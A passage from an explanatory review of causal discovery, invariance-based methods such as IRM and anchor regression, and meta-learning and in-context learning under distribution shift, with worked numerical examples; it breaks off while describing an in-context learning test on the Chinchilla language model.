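The researchers then used the protein data to create problems with known answers. When they deleted the protein PKC, STRUBI correctly detected a hidden common cause and found three of the four proteins that PKC directly affects, along with two proteins further downstream. When they kept only the cells with the highest 20% of PKC levels and then deleted PKC, STRUBI correctly detected selection and found six of the eight ancestors, but also included three other proteins.

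These are good results for data that may violate the method's assumptions. Nanavati and colleagues assume that each mechanism differs between two environments less than half the time. For the same proteins, Perry and colleagues counted differences about 81% of the time, although hidden variables could have inflated that figure.

### Networks trained to output causal graphs

Some researchers train a neural network to do causal discovery instead of designing a procedure by hand. They generate thousands of random graphs, give each one random mechanisms and noise, and simulate a dataset from it. The network learns to predict the graph from the dataset. The researchers use simulated data because very few real datasets come with a known causal graph.

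Such a network is an ordinarily trained predictor, so it can fail when real data differ from the simulations. In *Test Time Training for Supervised Causal Learning*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested AVICI, a leading open-source network trained on a wide variety of simulated systems. They measured accuracy as the chance, in per cent, that a method rates a true arrow above a false one, so 50 is no better than guessing. AVICI scored 97.8 on data like its training set but 62.3 on measurements of the 11 proteins. PC, a classical algorithm based on independence tests, scored 67.1 on the proteins.

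The researchers varied the type of graph, the mechanisms and the noise separately to find out which differences matter. A change in any of them reduced accuracy, and new mechanisms usually reduced it most. Training on more varied data did not solve the problem. In one experiment, a second network that predicts only which variables are linked scored 100 on familiar data and 66.5 on data with unfamiliar mechanisms. When its training included every type of graph, mechanism and noise in the test, but not in the same combination, it scored 74.4.

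### Training a new network for each dataset

To address this, Deng and colleagues train a network specifically for the dataset at hand. They start with a rough graph from a classical method and make 2,000 random attempts to add, remove or reverse an arrow. They tend to keep edits that improve a score, which rises with the graph's fit to the real data and falls with the number of arrows. For each of the last 200 graphs, they fit mechanisms to the real data and simulate a new dataset. They then train the network on these 200 pairs of graphs and datasets, and apply it to the real data.

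| Test data | PC | AVICI | Network trained for the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, similar to AVICI's training data | 61.1 | 97.8 | 91.8 |
| Simulated, linear with unfamiliar noise | 60.9 | 75.6 | 86.3 |
| Simulated, polynomial mechanisms | 59.8 | 81.7 | 83.0 |
| Realistic simulation of gene activity | 58.1 | 65.4 | 80.1 |
| Measured proteins | 67.1 | 62.3 | 78.9 |

The new network outperformed AVICI except on data similar to AVICI's training data, though the difference for polynomial mechanisms was small compared with the variation between runs. Training the network also improved on the search alone. On the protein data, the trained network scored 78.9, compared with 66.6 for the best graph from the search and 61.8 for the initial graph.

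The method depends heavily on the graph it starts from. With a random starting graph, it scored only 58.6 on the proteins, or 71.9 with a longer search. It also takes about half an hour for 10 variables and two hours for 30, whereas a pre-trained network needs no new training. The protein result comes from a single dataset, and the graph used to score it includes some of the arrows that Perry and colleagues' analysis cast doubt on.

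The simulated datasets contain no new observations either. They can help a network make better use of the real data, but they can't determine a direction that the data and the assumed form of the mechanisms leave open. Shifts between environments are still useful for that, so Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) combine them with simulated training data in *Test-Time Learning of Causal Structure from Interventional Data*. They add a variable for each environment, generate training data to match the combined dataset and train classifiers to find the links and the colliders. An arrow from an environment variable shows which mechanism changed in that environment, so nobody has to supply this information.

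On 14 benchmark graphs, the F1 score of Chen and colleagues' method was on average 50% higher than the next best method's for identifying the changed mechanisms, and 14% higher for the causal graph. But on a network of over 100 variables, its score for the graph was only 0.27, against 0.47 for a rival method that was given the changed mechanisms. All the data in these main tests were simulated, with 10,000 samples per environment and only one changed mechanism in each experiment. Few real collections of datasets are as large or have shifts as localised.

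## Can a predictor be made robust by relying on stable relations?

Predicting a single variable may not require the whole causal graph. If the variable's mechanism stays the same, its direct causes predict it equally well wherever the data come from. *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023) credits Haavelmo with formalising this first. More recent methods compare environments to find such stable relations and predict from those alone.

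### Why direct causes give the lowest worst-case error

Arjovsky and colleagues give a small example in which X1 causes Y and Y causes X2:

Y = X1 + noise, X2 = Y + noise

X1 and the noise in Y each have variance σ², and the noise in X2 has variance 1. The best predictor of Y from both inputs is

X1 / (σ² + 1) + σ² X2 / (σ² + 1)

If σ² is 10, the weights are 0.09 for X1 and 0.91 for X2, so the predictor relies almost entirely on the effect, X2. Its mean squared error is 0.91, compared with 10 for a predictor that uses only X1. If a faulty instrument then adds 100 to every reading of X2, the error of the predictor that uses both variables rises to about 8,300, while the error of the one that uses only X1 stays at 10.

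Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, prove a general version. If the relation between Y and some set of inputs S is the same in every environment, but everything else may change, then no predictor has a lower worst-case error than the best one that uses only S. For linear relations, the argument is the same as for the scanner mark. The predictor based on S has the same error everywhere, and no other predictor can do better in an environment where the other inputs are pure noise.

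The direct causes of Y have a stable relation to Y if the data include all of them and Y's own mechanism never changes. If a cause is missing, its shifts can alter the relation between Y and the recorded causes, as happened when a dataset omitted rain. The robustness guarantee covers arbitrarily large changes in the other inputs. If real changes are more limited, another predictor may have a lower worst-case error.

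Researchers can test whether a relation is the same across their training environments, but not whether it will hold in a new one.

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also compare average errors in a model where one input is an effect of Y and the strength of that effect varies randomly between environments. If the average strength is zero, the stable predictor outperforms ordinary training both on average and in the worst case. Otherwise, its average error is sure to be lower only when the strength varies enough.

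### Invariant causal prediction

Researchers rarely know which inputs directly cause the target. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) proposes a way to find them, which tests every subset of the inputs to see whether its relation to the target is the same in all environments. The method returns only the inputs that appear in every subset that passes. One version of the test fits a single linear regression to the pooled data and checks whether its errors have the same mean and variance in each environment.

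Suppose a researcher uses the city's records of rain, wet roads and skids to predict wet roads. Rain is the only direct cause of wet roads, and skids are an effect. The results depend on which years the researcher compares with an ordinary year.

| Inputs tested | Rainy year | Year with better tyres | Both of these years | Year with better drainage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | fails | passes | fails | fails |
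| Rain | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Skids | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Rain and skids | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| **Result** | **rain** | **nothing** | **rain** | **no subset passes** |

Better tyres do not affect how often roads are wet, so the empty subset passes in the second column. Because that subset has no members, no input is common to all passing subsets, and the method returns nothing. The method also returns nothing if two subsets that share no input both pass. For example, if two weather stations record almost the same rainfall, either record may pass without the other.

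Better drainage changes the target's own mechanism, which violates the method's main assumption. No subset passes, so the researcher can at least tell that something is wrong.

The caution buys a guarantee. If each test wrongly rejects a stable relation with probability at most α, then

P(every input returned is a direct cause) ≥ 1 − α

The true set of causes passes with probability at least 1 − α, and when it does, the result contains only true causes. The result is smaller when there is little data or the environments are very similar, but the guarantee still holds. The researcher does not need to know what changed between environments.

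Peters and colleagues illustrate the test with data from experiments that disabled genes. One gene's activity varied clearly more in the experiments than in the undisturbed cells. Once the researchers took a second gene's activity into account, they could no longer detect a difference, so the second gene is a plausible cause of the first's activity.

The method is better suited to finding causes than to making predictions, since it leaves nothing to predict from when it selects no inputs. It is also slow, because it tests every subset of the inputs, and 20 inputs have more than a million subsets. In Arjovsky and colleagues' example, it would reject even the true cause if the noise in Y had variance 10 in one environment and 20 in another.

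### Invariant risk minimisation

Searching through subsets of inputs doesn't help with photographs, because individual pixels are not causes of the label. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which learns the features as well. A network Φ turns each input into features, and a classifier w predicts the label from them. IRM chooses both to

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ)

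subject to w being the best possible classifier for those features in every training environment e. If the features include colour, for example, the best way to use colour differs between environments, so no single classifier satisfies the condition.

This problem has two levels, because checking one candidate Φ means finding the best classifier in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with something easier to compute. They multiply the network's output by a number w, fixed at 1, and penalise the network if changing w slightly would reduce the loss in any environment:

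minimise Σₑ { Rₑ(Φ) + λ [slope of Rₑ(w × Φ) at w = 1]² }

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty.

The coloured digits show how the penalty works. If the label, colour and shape are each coded as +1 or −1 and the loss is squared error, a predictor that outputs 0.7 for one colour and −0.7 for the other is penalised in both environments. The multiplier that minimises its loss is 1.14 where colour matches the label 90% of the time and 0.86 where it matches 80% of the time, rather than 1. A predictor that outputs 0.5 or −0.5 according to shape incurs no penalty, because its best multiplier is 1 in both environments.

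In the experiment, a network trained with this penalty got 70.8% accuracy in training and 66.9% at test. Ordinary training got 17.1% at test, and the best predictor that ignores colour would get 75%. IRM thus recovered most of the lost accuracy, although nothing in its training identified colour as the problem.

However, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that Arjovsky and colleagues used the test environment to choose λ and other settings, which a developer facing a new environment could not do. When Kamath and colleagues tried random settings with squared error, IRM still usually had a much lower test loss than ordinary training. But when they used only the training environments to pick the best IRM network, its test loss was notably higher than that of a predictor that always outputs zero.

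### Too few environments

Unstable features can look stable when there are few environments. Suppose two measurements, A and B, each have noise of variance 1. At one hospital, A averages 1 for sick patients and −1 for healthy ones, while B averages 3 and −3. At a second hospital, the averages for A and B are swapped. Neither measurement is stable, but their sum averages 4 for sick patients and −4 for healthy ones at both hospitals, so IRM would accept the sum as a stable feature. At a third hospital, where both measurements average lower for sick patients than for healthy ones, the sum would point to the wrong diagnosis.

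Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyse a model in which the label influences some stable features and some unstable "environmental" ones, and the learner sees a mixture of them all. They prove that, if the mixture is linear, IRM finds the best stable predictor when there are more training environments than environmental features. If there are not, its solution relies on environmental features. The example has two training hospitals and two environmental features, so a third hospital would generally solve the problem. Real images are likely to have far more environmental features than anyone has training environments.

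Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, when the mixture is not linear, some predictor nearly minimises the penalised loss and behaves almost exactly like the best stable predictor on training data, but behaves like an ordinarily trained one in sufficiently different environments. If the unstable relations are reversed in those environments, its accuracy is close to zero. The proof shows that the objective can't rule out such a predictor, but it doesn't show that training would produce one.

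### When the penalty misses its target

Even with enough environments, IRM's practical version can choose the wrong predictor. Kamath and colleagues reduce the coloured digits to two inputs, shape and colour. In one case, shape matches the label 90% of the time in every environment, while colour matches it 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other and 10% at test. They calculate each method's loss for unlimited data, using half the squared error.

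| Predictor | Training, colour 80% | Training, colour 75% | Test, colour 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, exact two-level version | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM, practical version with the heaviest penalty | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always outputs zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The practical version does worse than ordinary training because it relies more on colour. Its predictor outputs 0.96 when both inputs point to a positive label, but only 0.29 when shape points to a positive label and colour to a negative one. The penalty measures only whether multiplying all the outputs by the same number would lower the loss, so it can miss cases where one output should go up and another down.

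Adding more environments of this kind would not expose the error. The slope in the penalty is a linear function of how often colour matches the label, so if it is zero in two environments, it is zero in all of them. The best multiplier for this faulty predictor is therefore 1 even in the test environment.

The damage affects confidence but not accuracy, because all three trained predictors follow shape when the inputs disagree and so choose the right label 90% of the time. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on coloured digit images with these percentages, the practical version of IRM and ordinary training had about the same test loss. IRM did worse when the network processed shape and colour separately, which is closer to the two-input problem.

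Small samples cause another difficulty. To imitate sampling error, Kamath and colleagues took the original problem, where shape matches 75% of the time, and changed this figure to 75.5%, 74.5% and 74.9% in three environments. With the heaviest penalty, the practical version then learned to output zero for every input. It can tolerate such differences with a moderate penalty, but there is no established way to choose one.

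The penalty can also reject a true cause. *GRIT* (2025) gives the example Y = Z³, where Z is symmetrically distributed over −2, −1, 1 and 2. The relation never changes, but the best straight line through the data has a slope of 1.9 if |Z| is 2 in 10% of cases and 3.9 if it is 2 in 90%. A method that requires one linear predictor to be best everywhere would treat Z as unstable.

Some later methods require a predictor's error to be equal across environments. Cheng et al. (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, describe one such method, V-REx, as more stable in practice than IRM. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the causal predictor must be the one with the lowest error among linear predictors whose error is equal across environments. One condition is that the causal predictor has the same error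 in every environment. This fails in the example with X1 and X2 if the noise in Y has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in another, although IRM allows for such differences. Cheng et al. add that researchers designed these methods mainly for classifying images and tabular data, not for generating text.

### A compromise for moderate shifts

Guarding against every possible shift by using only causes sacrifices accuracy if real shifts are mild, because a mild shift destroys only part of the information in effects and other non-causal inputs. In the example with X1 and X2, the predictor that uses both inputs has an error of 0.91, compared with 10 for the one that uses only the cause. A fault that added 2 to every reading of X2 would raise the first predictor's error to 4.2. Using only the cause would not be better unless the fault added more than 3.3, which is over three times the standard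 deviation of the noise in X2.

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, offer a choice between the two extremes. An *anchor* is a variable that influences the system from outside, such as a record of which environment each case came from. The method splits each prediction error into the part that the anchor predicts and the rest, and then minimises

average of (rest)² + γ × average of (part predicted by the anchor)²

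If γ = 1, this is ordinary linear regression. A larger γ puts more weight on errors that differ systematically between environments.

In the researchers' main example, the anchor A is +1 or −1, a hidden variable H influences both X and Y, and all the noise has variance 1:

X = A + H + noise, Y = X + 2H + noise

Raising X by one unit raises Y by one unit, so the causal slope is 1. But a high value of X also suggests a high value of H, so ordinary regression gives a slope of 1.67. Anchor regression with γ = 5 gives 1.29. The table shows the mean squared error in a new environment where a fixed shift replaces A.

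| Shift in X | Ordinary regression | Anchor regression, γ = 5 | Causal slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 1.8 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 14.3 | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 47.7 | 12.2 | 5.0 |

Ordinary regression predicts better than the causal slope until the shift is twice the size of those in training. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that anchor regression minimises the largest error over all shifts up to √γ times the strength seen in training, or about 2.2 times when γ = 5. Whoever chooses γ must therefore judge how large future shifts might be. The guarantee covers only linear systems, and only shifts in the directions in which the anchor moved the training data.

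A causal slope does not protect against shifts in the hidden variable itself. If H rises by 3 in this example, the error is 41 with the causal slope and 19 with ordinary regression. The causal slope ignores the information X carries about H, which now matters most. Anchor regression can protect against such shifts if the anchor also influenced H in training.

### Which stable information to use

An effect of the label can be as stable an input as a direct cause. The medical sign in the scanner example is an effect of the disease, and it is equally reliable at every hospital. In a simulation from *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025), a predictor based on ten direct causes of the label is wrong 20% of the time in all three environments, while one based on a single effect is wrong only 3% to 5% of the time, because the way the label produces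 that effect does not change. This is consistent with the worst-case theorem, which applies to the direct causes only if every other input may change arbitrarily.

*Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) proves that using everything whose mechanism is stable can make a predictor less robust. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease and a clinic can use either of two test machines. The first gives results unrelated to the disease. The second is positive for all sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. How each machine works never changes, but how clinics assign patients to machines does. A predictor that uses the test result but ignores the assignment would give a 53% chance of disease to a patient who tests positive on the second machine, and a 10% chance to anyone tested on the first.

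Now suppose a clinic sends every sick patient to the first machine and every healthy one to the second. The predictor gives all the sick patients a 10% chance of having the disease and a tenth of the healthy ones a 53% chance. Its mean squared error is 0.106, worse than the 0.09 from ignoring the tests and giving everyone a 10% chance. The test result is a stable input, but what it indicates depends on which machine was used, and the relation between machine and disease can change. Liu, Zheng and colleagues therefore estimate the worst-case error for different sets of stable inputs and choose the set with the lowest. When they predicted the severity of Alzheimer's disease from brain measurements, their estimates tracked the largest errors across patient groups better than an earlier method's validation loss did.

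*Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) examines more generally what success in unseen environments requires. The predictor must be optimal in every training environment, and its features must keep all the stable information about the label, but these conditions are not sufficient. Success is guaranteed if the training environments cover every combination of stable and unstable features, or if the predictor's features are known to contain nothing unstable. A few environments are not enough to verify either condition. Vuong and colleagues argue that methods which try hard to remove unstable information may also discard stable information, and so do worse than ordinary training.

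Their analysis applies only if the same predictor is optimal in every environment. The coloured digits do not meet this condition, because colour adds information about the label and the best way to use it differs between environments.

### Bounding the error in an unseen environment

Even when the data do not determine a predictor's error in a new environment, it may be possible to calculate how large that error could be. Jalaldoust and colleagues call this problem *partial transportability*. The researcher supplies a causal graph and states which mechanisms might differ between environments. The method then searches for the causal model that maximises the predictor's error in the new environment while remaining consistent with the training data and the assumptions.

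The search is manageable when there is one input X and one label Y, each either 0 or 1. However complicated the process behind Y, it can respond to X in only four ways in each case: it is always 0, always 1, the same as X or the opposite of X. Combined with the two values of X, this gives eight possibilities, so eight probabilities describe an environment. The assumptions and the data become linear equations in these probabilities, and standard software can find the largest possible error.

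In one example with two training environments, a predictor is wrong in 11% of cases in the first and 6% in the second. A new environment shares the label's mechanism with the first and the input's mechanism with the second. Because a hidden variable influences both input and label, the data do not determine the error rate in the new environment, but it can't be above about 18%.

For images, Jalaldoust and colleagues represent the mechanisms with neural networks that share parameters wherever the mechanisms are assumed to be the same. They also use the bound for training. Their algorithm finds the environment where the current predictor performs worst, generates data from it, retrains the predictor on all the data generated so far, and repeats.

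On the coloured digits, they estimated worst-case error rates of 95% for ordinary training and 65% for IRM. Their method reached about 25%, the lowest possible. However, they had given it a causal graph in which only the mechanism for colour could change, whereas IRM had to infer from two environments which relation was unstable.

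## Can a learner be trained to adapt to new distributions?

A predictor that relies only on stable relations does not change once it is in use. In the scanner example, it gets 75% of diagnoses right at every hospital, but a learner that adapted to the new hospital could reach 90% there. *Meta-learning* prepares a learner to adapt by giving it practice on many tasks or environments.

The training has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the learner adapts to one task using a small sample. The outer loop then measures how well the adapted learner does on that task and adjusts the learner's starting settings so that the next adaptation goes better. Bengio and colleagues' method for inferring causal direction has the same two loops, but its outer loop adjusts a belief about which variable is the cause.

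### A good place to start

In *model-agnostic meta-learning* (MAML), the outer loop learns a starting point. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, designed it to work with any model that learns by gradient descent. For each task i, the inner loop takes one or a few steps from a shared set of parameters θ:

θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)

Here Lᵢ is the loss on task i and α is the step size. The outer loop chooses θ to

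minimise Σᵢ Lᵢ(θᵢ′) = Σᵢ Lᵢ(θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ))

Ordinary training on the pooled tasks would minimise Σᵢ Lᵢ(θ), the loss before any adaptation.

A one-parameter example shows the difference. Suppose task A has the loss θ², with its minimum at 0, and task B has the loss 4(θ − 10)², with its minimum at 10. Pooled training settles at θ = 8, because an error on task B adds four times as much loss as an equal error on task A. Task B's loss is also steeper, so the learner corrects its errors there faster. With a step size of 0.1, one gradient step removes 80% of the distance to task B's optimum but only 20% of the distance to task A's. The losses after one step are therefore 0.64θ² and 0.16(θ − 10)², and their sum is lowest at θ = 2.

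| Starting point | Total loss before adapting | Task A after one step | Task B after one step | Total after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 8 (pooled training) | 80 | 41.0 | 0.6 | 41.6 |
| θ = 2 (MAML) | 260 | 2.6 | 10.2 | 12.8 |

MAML starts close to task A because the learner makes slow progress on that task. Without adaptation, this starting point is much worse than the pooled one. The starting point also matters less if there is time for many steps, since the total loss from θ = 8 would be below 0.01 after 20 steps. With only a handful of examples, however, a learner that takes many steps may fit the accidental features of those examples instead of the task.

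The outer loop takes a lot of computation because θᵢ′ depends on θ, so its gradient involves second derivatives. A simpler version ignores this dependence. In the example, it would settle at θ = 5, for a total loss of 20 after one step. But Finn and colleagues found almost no difference between the two versions on photographs, and the simpler one was faster, needing about a third less time for the network's computations.

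The first test of MAML used sine waves that differed in height and phase. A network trained in the ordinary way on all the waves pooled together could not adapt to a new wave from five points, because the training waves had different outputs for the same input. The MAML network could reconstruct the whole wave even when all the points lay in one half of the input range.

For the photographs, each new task had five kinds of object that were absent from training, so random guessing would get 20% right. With one labelled picture of each, MAML got 48.7% right, compared with 28.9% for a conventionally trained network fine-tuned on the same pictures. With five of each, the figures were 63.1% and 49.8%.

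### Fast learning or reused features?

Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, found that a MAML network mostly doesn't reorganise itself quickly for each new task. They repeated the photograph test while preventing parts of the network from adapting.

| What adapts to the new task | Accuracy, one picture per class | Accuracy, five pictures per class |
|---|---|---|
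| The whole network | 46.9% | 63.1% |
| Only the final layer, at test | 46.3% | 61.0% |
| Only the final layer, in training and at test | 46.7% | 61.5% |
| Nothing | 48.0% | 62.2% |

For the last row, the researchers removed the final layer and labelled each new picture by comparing its features with those of the labelled pictures. The features were the same for every task. The network had learned them in the outer loop, and the inner loop added very little.

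Practising on many tasks still helped. A network trained to classify all the training classes at once got 39.7% with one picture per class, using the same comparison. Features from an untrained network got 32.9%.

The fact that a network needs to change only its last layer is weak evidence for localised change, because the benchmark's design makes this result likely. Each task assigns classes to the network's outputs in an arbitrary order, which forces the final layer to change, while all the photographs come from one collection, so the same visual features remain useful. Reusing these features may work less well if the new pictures come from elsewhere. *Meta-ticket* (2022) describes tests of this kind, in which BOIL, a method that adapts the earlier layers and keeps the final one fixed, did better than MAML.

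### Practising on simulated shifts

MAML needs labelled examples from the new task. Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Generalize*, use a similar procedure to train a predictor that needs no data at all from the new environment. Their method, MLDG, repeatedly splits the training environments into two groups. It takes a trial step that reduces the loss F on one group, then checks the loss G on the other:

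minimise F(θ) + βG(θ − αF′(θ))

The number β sets the weight of the check. If the step is small, this is approximately

F(θ) + βG(θ) − αβ F′(θ)·G′(θ)

The last term favours parameters at which a step in the same direction reduces both groups' losses. Suppose the scanner mark indicates disease at one training hospital and health at another. Giving the mark more weight would reduce the loss at one hospital and increase it at the other, whereas giving the medical sign more weight would reduce the loss at both. MLDG therefore discourages reliance on the mark. But if the mark indicated disease at every training hospital, the simulated shifts would not reveal that it is unreliable.

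The researchers tested MLDG on 9,991 pictures of seven kinds of object in four styles (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches). They trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. Average accuracy was 70.0%, compared with 67.2% for pooled training. The largest gain was on sketches, where accuracy rose from 53.1% to 59.0%. When they removed the trial step but kept the rest of the procedure, the average fell to 67.9%, so most of the modest gain came from the simulated shifts.

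MLDG also improved a simulated agent that balances a pole on a moving cart. On pole lengths not seen in training, the agent kept the pole up for an average of 165 steps out of 200. An agent trained on all the training lengths together averaged 97 steps, which was worse than the 134 steps averaged by an agent trained on a single length. Training on more environments can evidently make a learner worse if those environments require different behaviour.

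### Adapting without labels

Users often have plenty of new inputs but no labels for them. Zhang, Marklund and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Risk Minimization*, train a learner to adapt from the inputs alone. They give the example of a handwritten character that could be a "2" or an "a". After adapting to 50 unlabelled characters by the same writer, which could show how that person writes a "2" and an "a", the network correctly chose "a". It chose "2" when it had only two characters to adapt to.

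The inner loop uses a function h to turn the original parameters and K unlabelled inputs into new parameters:

θ′ = h(θ, x₁, …, x_K)

The outer loop then compares the adapted predictor's predictions with the true labels and improves both θ and h. Training requires labelled data grouped by writer or environment, but afterwards the learner needs only unlabelled inputs.

The version that did best in most tests uses a very simple h. Many image networks rescale their internal signals using the average and spread of those signals in the training data. This version recalculates the averages and spreads from the new inputs. Each training batch contains inputs from one environment, so the network can learn to use the rescaling. To check whether this training matters, the researchers also applied the rescaling to an ordinarily trained network. They tested all three networks on 35 new writers and on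 small photographs with 22 kinds of distortion absent from training.

| Network | Writers, average | Worst writer | Distortions, average | Worst distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 49.6% |
| Ordinary training, then rescaling | 81.1% | 66.9% | 79.4% | 62.5% |
| Training with rescaling by environment | 85.7% | 72.6% | 80.9% | 71.1% |

Most of the average improvement came from the rescaling itself for distortions, but from training the network to use the rescaling for writers. In tests, the method also worked when images arrived one at a time, coming close to full accuracy after 10 rotated digits or 25 distorted photographs.

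Zhang and colleagues point out that this kind of adaptation can't help if the distribution of inputs carries no information about how to label them. Even when it does, more than one explanation may fit, as when the sign and the mark disagree more often at a new hospital. If the mark had often changed between training hospitals and the sign never had, a meta-learner would learn to treat low agreement as evidence of a reversed mark. It would then make the wrong correction at a hospital where the sign had changed instead.

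### Adapting without changing the weights

The inner loop can also take place entirely in a network's activations, the temporary values it computes as it processes an input. A recurrent network, for example, reads a sequence step by step and carries some of its activations forward. The outer loop trains the weights on many tasks, after which they stay fixed. On a new task, the activations store what the network has learned from the examples so far.

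*In-context learning* in transformers, the type of network behind most language models, works in a similar way. The user gives the network some examples followed by a new case, and its answer depends on the examples. Developers can train a network for this directly by giving it a long series of small datasets. Language models acquire the ability from predicting text, even though nobody has divided the text into tasks.

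Suppose a network has trained on thousands of hospitals. At half of them the scanner mark agrees with the diagnosis in 90% of cases, and at the other half in 10%. At a new hospital, the network only needs to identify which type it is. The majority among three labelled patients identifies the type correctly 97% of the time. So little data is enough because training has reduced the question to a choice between two possibilities.

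Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, treat MAML and in-context learning as two ways of choosing a predictor to suit the context. They prove that explicit and implicit adaptation are equivalent when the model uses squared error, fixed features and a linear final layer. Under these conditions, both amount to kernel ridge regression, a standard statistical method, with more weight given to earlier cases whose inputs and contexts resemble those of the new case. The proof doesn't cover networks that are still learning their features.

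The same idea works for data in tables. TabPFN, a transformer released in 2022, was trained on a very large number of simulated datasets, many of them generated from random causal graphs. A user gives it a labelled table and the rows to predict, and it predicts their labels without further training. Its developers made a version for drifting data that was also trained on simulated datasets whose mechanisms change over time. This version can learn to follow a trend in the relation between inputs and labels, whereas an ordinary network would treat old and recent rows alike. How well it copes with real drift depends on how closely the simulated changes resemble the real ones.

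### Learning to experiment

An agent that can act on its surroundings might learn which experiments to carry out, as well as how to adapt. In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent networks with no built-in notion of cause on small causal systems, to see whether causal reasoning would emerge.

Each system had five variables, one of them hidden, and every possible arrow had a strength of −1, 0 or 1. This gives 59,049 graphs, and the researchers kept 408 of them for testing. The agent had four steps to gather information. In the version with experiments, it could set a variable to 5 at each step and observe the others. In the quiz that followed, the researchers' program set one variable to −5, and the agent had to pick the variable that would now have the highest value. Its reward was the value of the variable it picked.

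Setting a variable changes its effects but not its causes (closing umbrellas does not stop the rain), so the quiz separates causal from correlational reasoning.

Even agents that could only observe the system, choosing which variable to see at an extreme value, earned more than the best possible strategy based on correlations (p = 6 × 10⁻⁵). They did better only when the variable in the quiz had a cause in the graph, which is where causal and correlational reasoning give different answers. Agents that could experiment did better still when a hidden variable influenced both the quiz variable and others (p = 10⁻⁵), though the difference across all graphs was marginal (p = 0.06). Agents that chose their own experiments also did better than those that experimented at random.

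The task was easier than causal discovery usually is, because the arrows always ran from lower-numbered variables to higher-numbered ones. An agent could have learned this order during training and then needed only to find out which arrows were present. The correlational strategy did not have this information. The experiment shows that a network can learn to use causal structure in new graphs, but it is weaker evidence that it can learn to discover causal directions.

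In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether a network could learn to experiment just by imitating an expert. Their agents had to predict the actions of an expert program that changed each of five variables, A to E, in turn and then used the results to make one variable as large as possible. D never influenced E in the causal graphs used for training, even indirectly, but it was the strongest influence on E in the test graphs.

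The agents still earned close to the maximum reward. Their choices matched the expert's more closely than those of four simpler rules, such as repeating whatever action had produced the highest value so far. This step was nontrivial because the network had separate inputs and outputs for each variable, and nothing in its design implied that D could act on E as other variables did.

Another test had ten variables, and a cue marked the five that mattered. The agents learned to experiment once on each of those five and ignore the others, even for combinations they had not seen in training. In follow-up tests, agents trained on linear systems could also cope with nonlinear ones.

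Passive training was enough here because the data contained the results of someone else's experiments. The agents also had to experiment at test time, since observing the new system was not enough. All the systems were small, and the expert's procedure revealed the whole graph, so the agents did not have to invent a way of experimenting.

### The same assumption, one level up

Meta-learning keeps the assumption of identical distributions but applies it to tasks instead of examples. Mäkinen, Loría and Kaski (2026), in *Bayesian Meta-Learning with Expert Feedback for Task-Shift Adaptation through Causal Embeddings*, note that most methods implicitly treat the training tasks and the new task as independent draws from one distribution. If they are not, what the learner carries over from the training tasks can make it perform worse on the new task than if it had started from scratch, which is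 called *negative transfer*.

A meta-learner has to generalise across tasks, so a dataset with many examples can still be small if it covers few tasks. Four hospitals with 100,000 scans each provide 400,000 examples but only four tasks.

In the example with losses θ² and 4(θ − 10)², MAML's start was 2 because tasks with an optimum near 10 were quick to learn. Suppose a new task has the loss (θ − 10)². The optimum is still 10, but gradient descent approaches it more slowly. After one step, MAML's start leaves a loss of 41.0, while the pooled start of 8 leaves only 2.6. MAML would still reach the optimum with further steps, because its inner loop is ordinary gradient descent.

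An in-context learner may not have even this protection. Suppose the network trained on hospitals where the mark agrees with the diagnosis in 90% or 10% of cases has learned the best possible strategy for those hospitals. At a new hospital, the mark is random. If it agrees with the diagnosis for 12 of 20 labelled patients, the odds that this is a 90% hospital rather than a 10% one are 9⁴ to 1, or 6,561 to 1. The network would follow the mark and get 50% right, whereas using the sign alone would get 75% right. It would rely on the sign only if the 20 patients split exactly evenly, which has an 18% chance. With 200 patients, the chance of an even split falls to 6%, so more data would usually make the network do worse.

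Whether real networks fail like this depends on how they generalise from their training, and controlled tests have had mixed results. AVICI, the network trained to output causal graphs, became less accurate whenever Deng and colleagues changed the type of graph, mechanism or noise. Lampinen and colleagues' agents handled a causal link that had been excluded from their training graphs, but the test systems were otherwise much like those in training.

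Lampinen and colleagues also tested in-context learning in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. They described a game in which objects differ in colour, shape and texture, and one of these features determines which object earns a reward. The player experiments by altering objects, then has to choose the right one. The model saw four example games in which the relevant feature was always one of two, for example colour or shape. It then played a game in which the relevant feature was the third, in this case texture.

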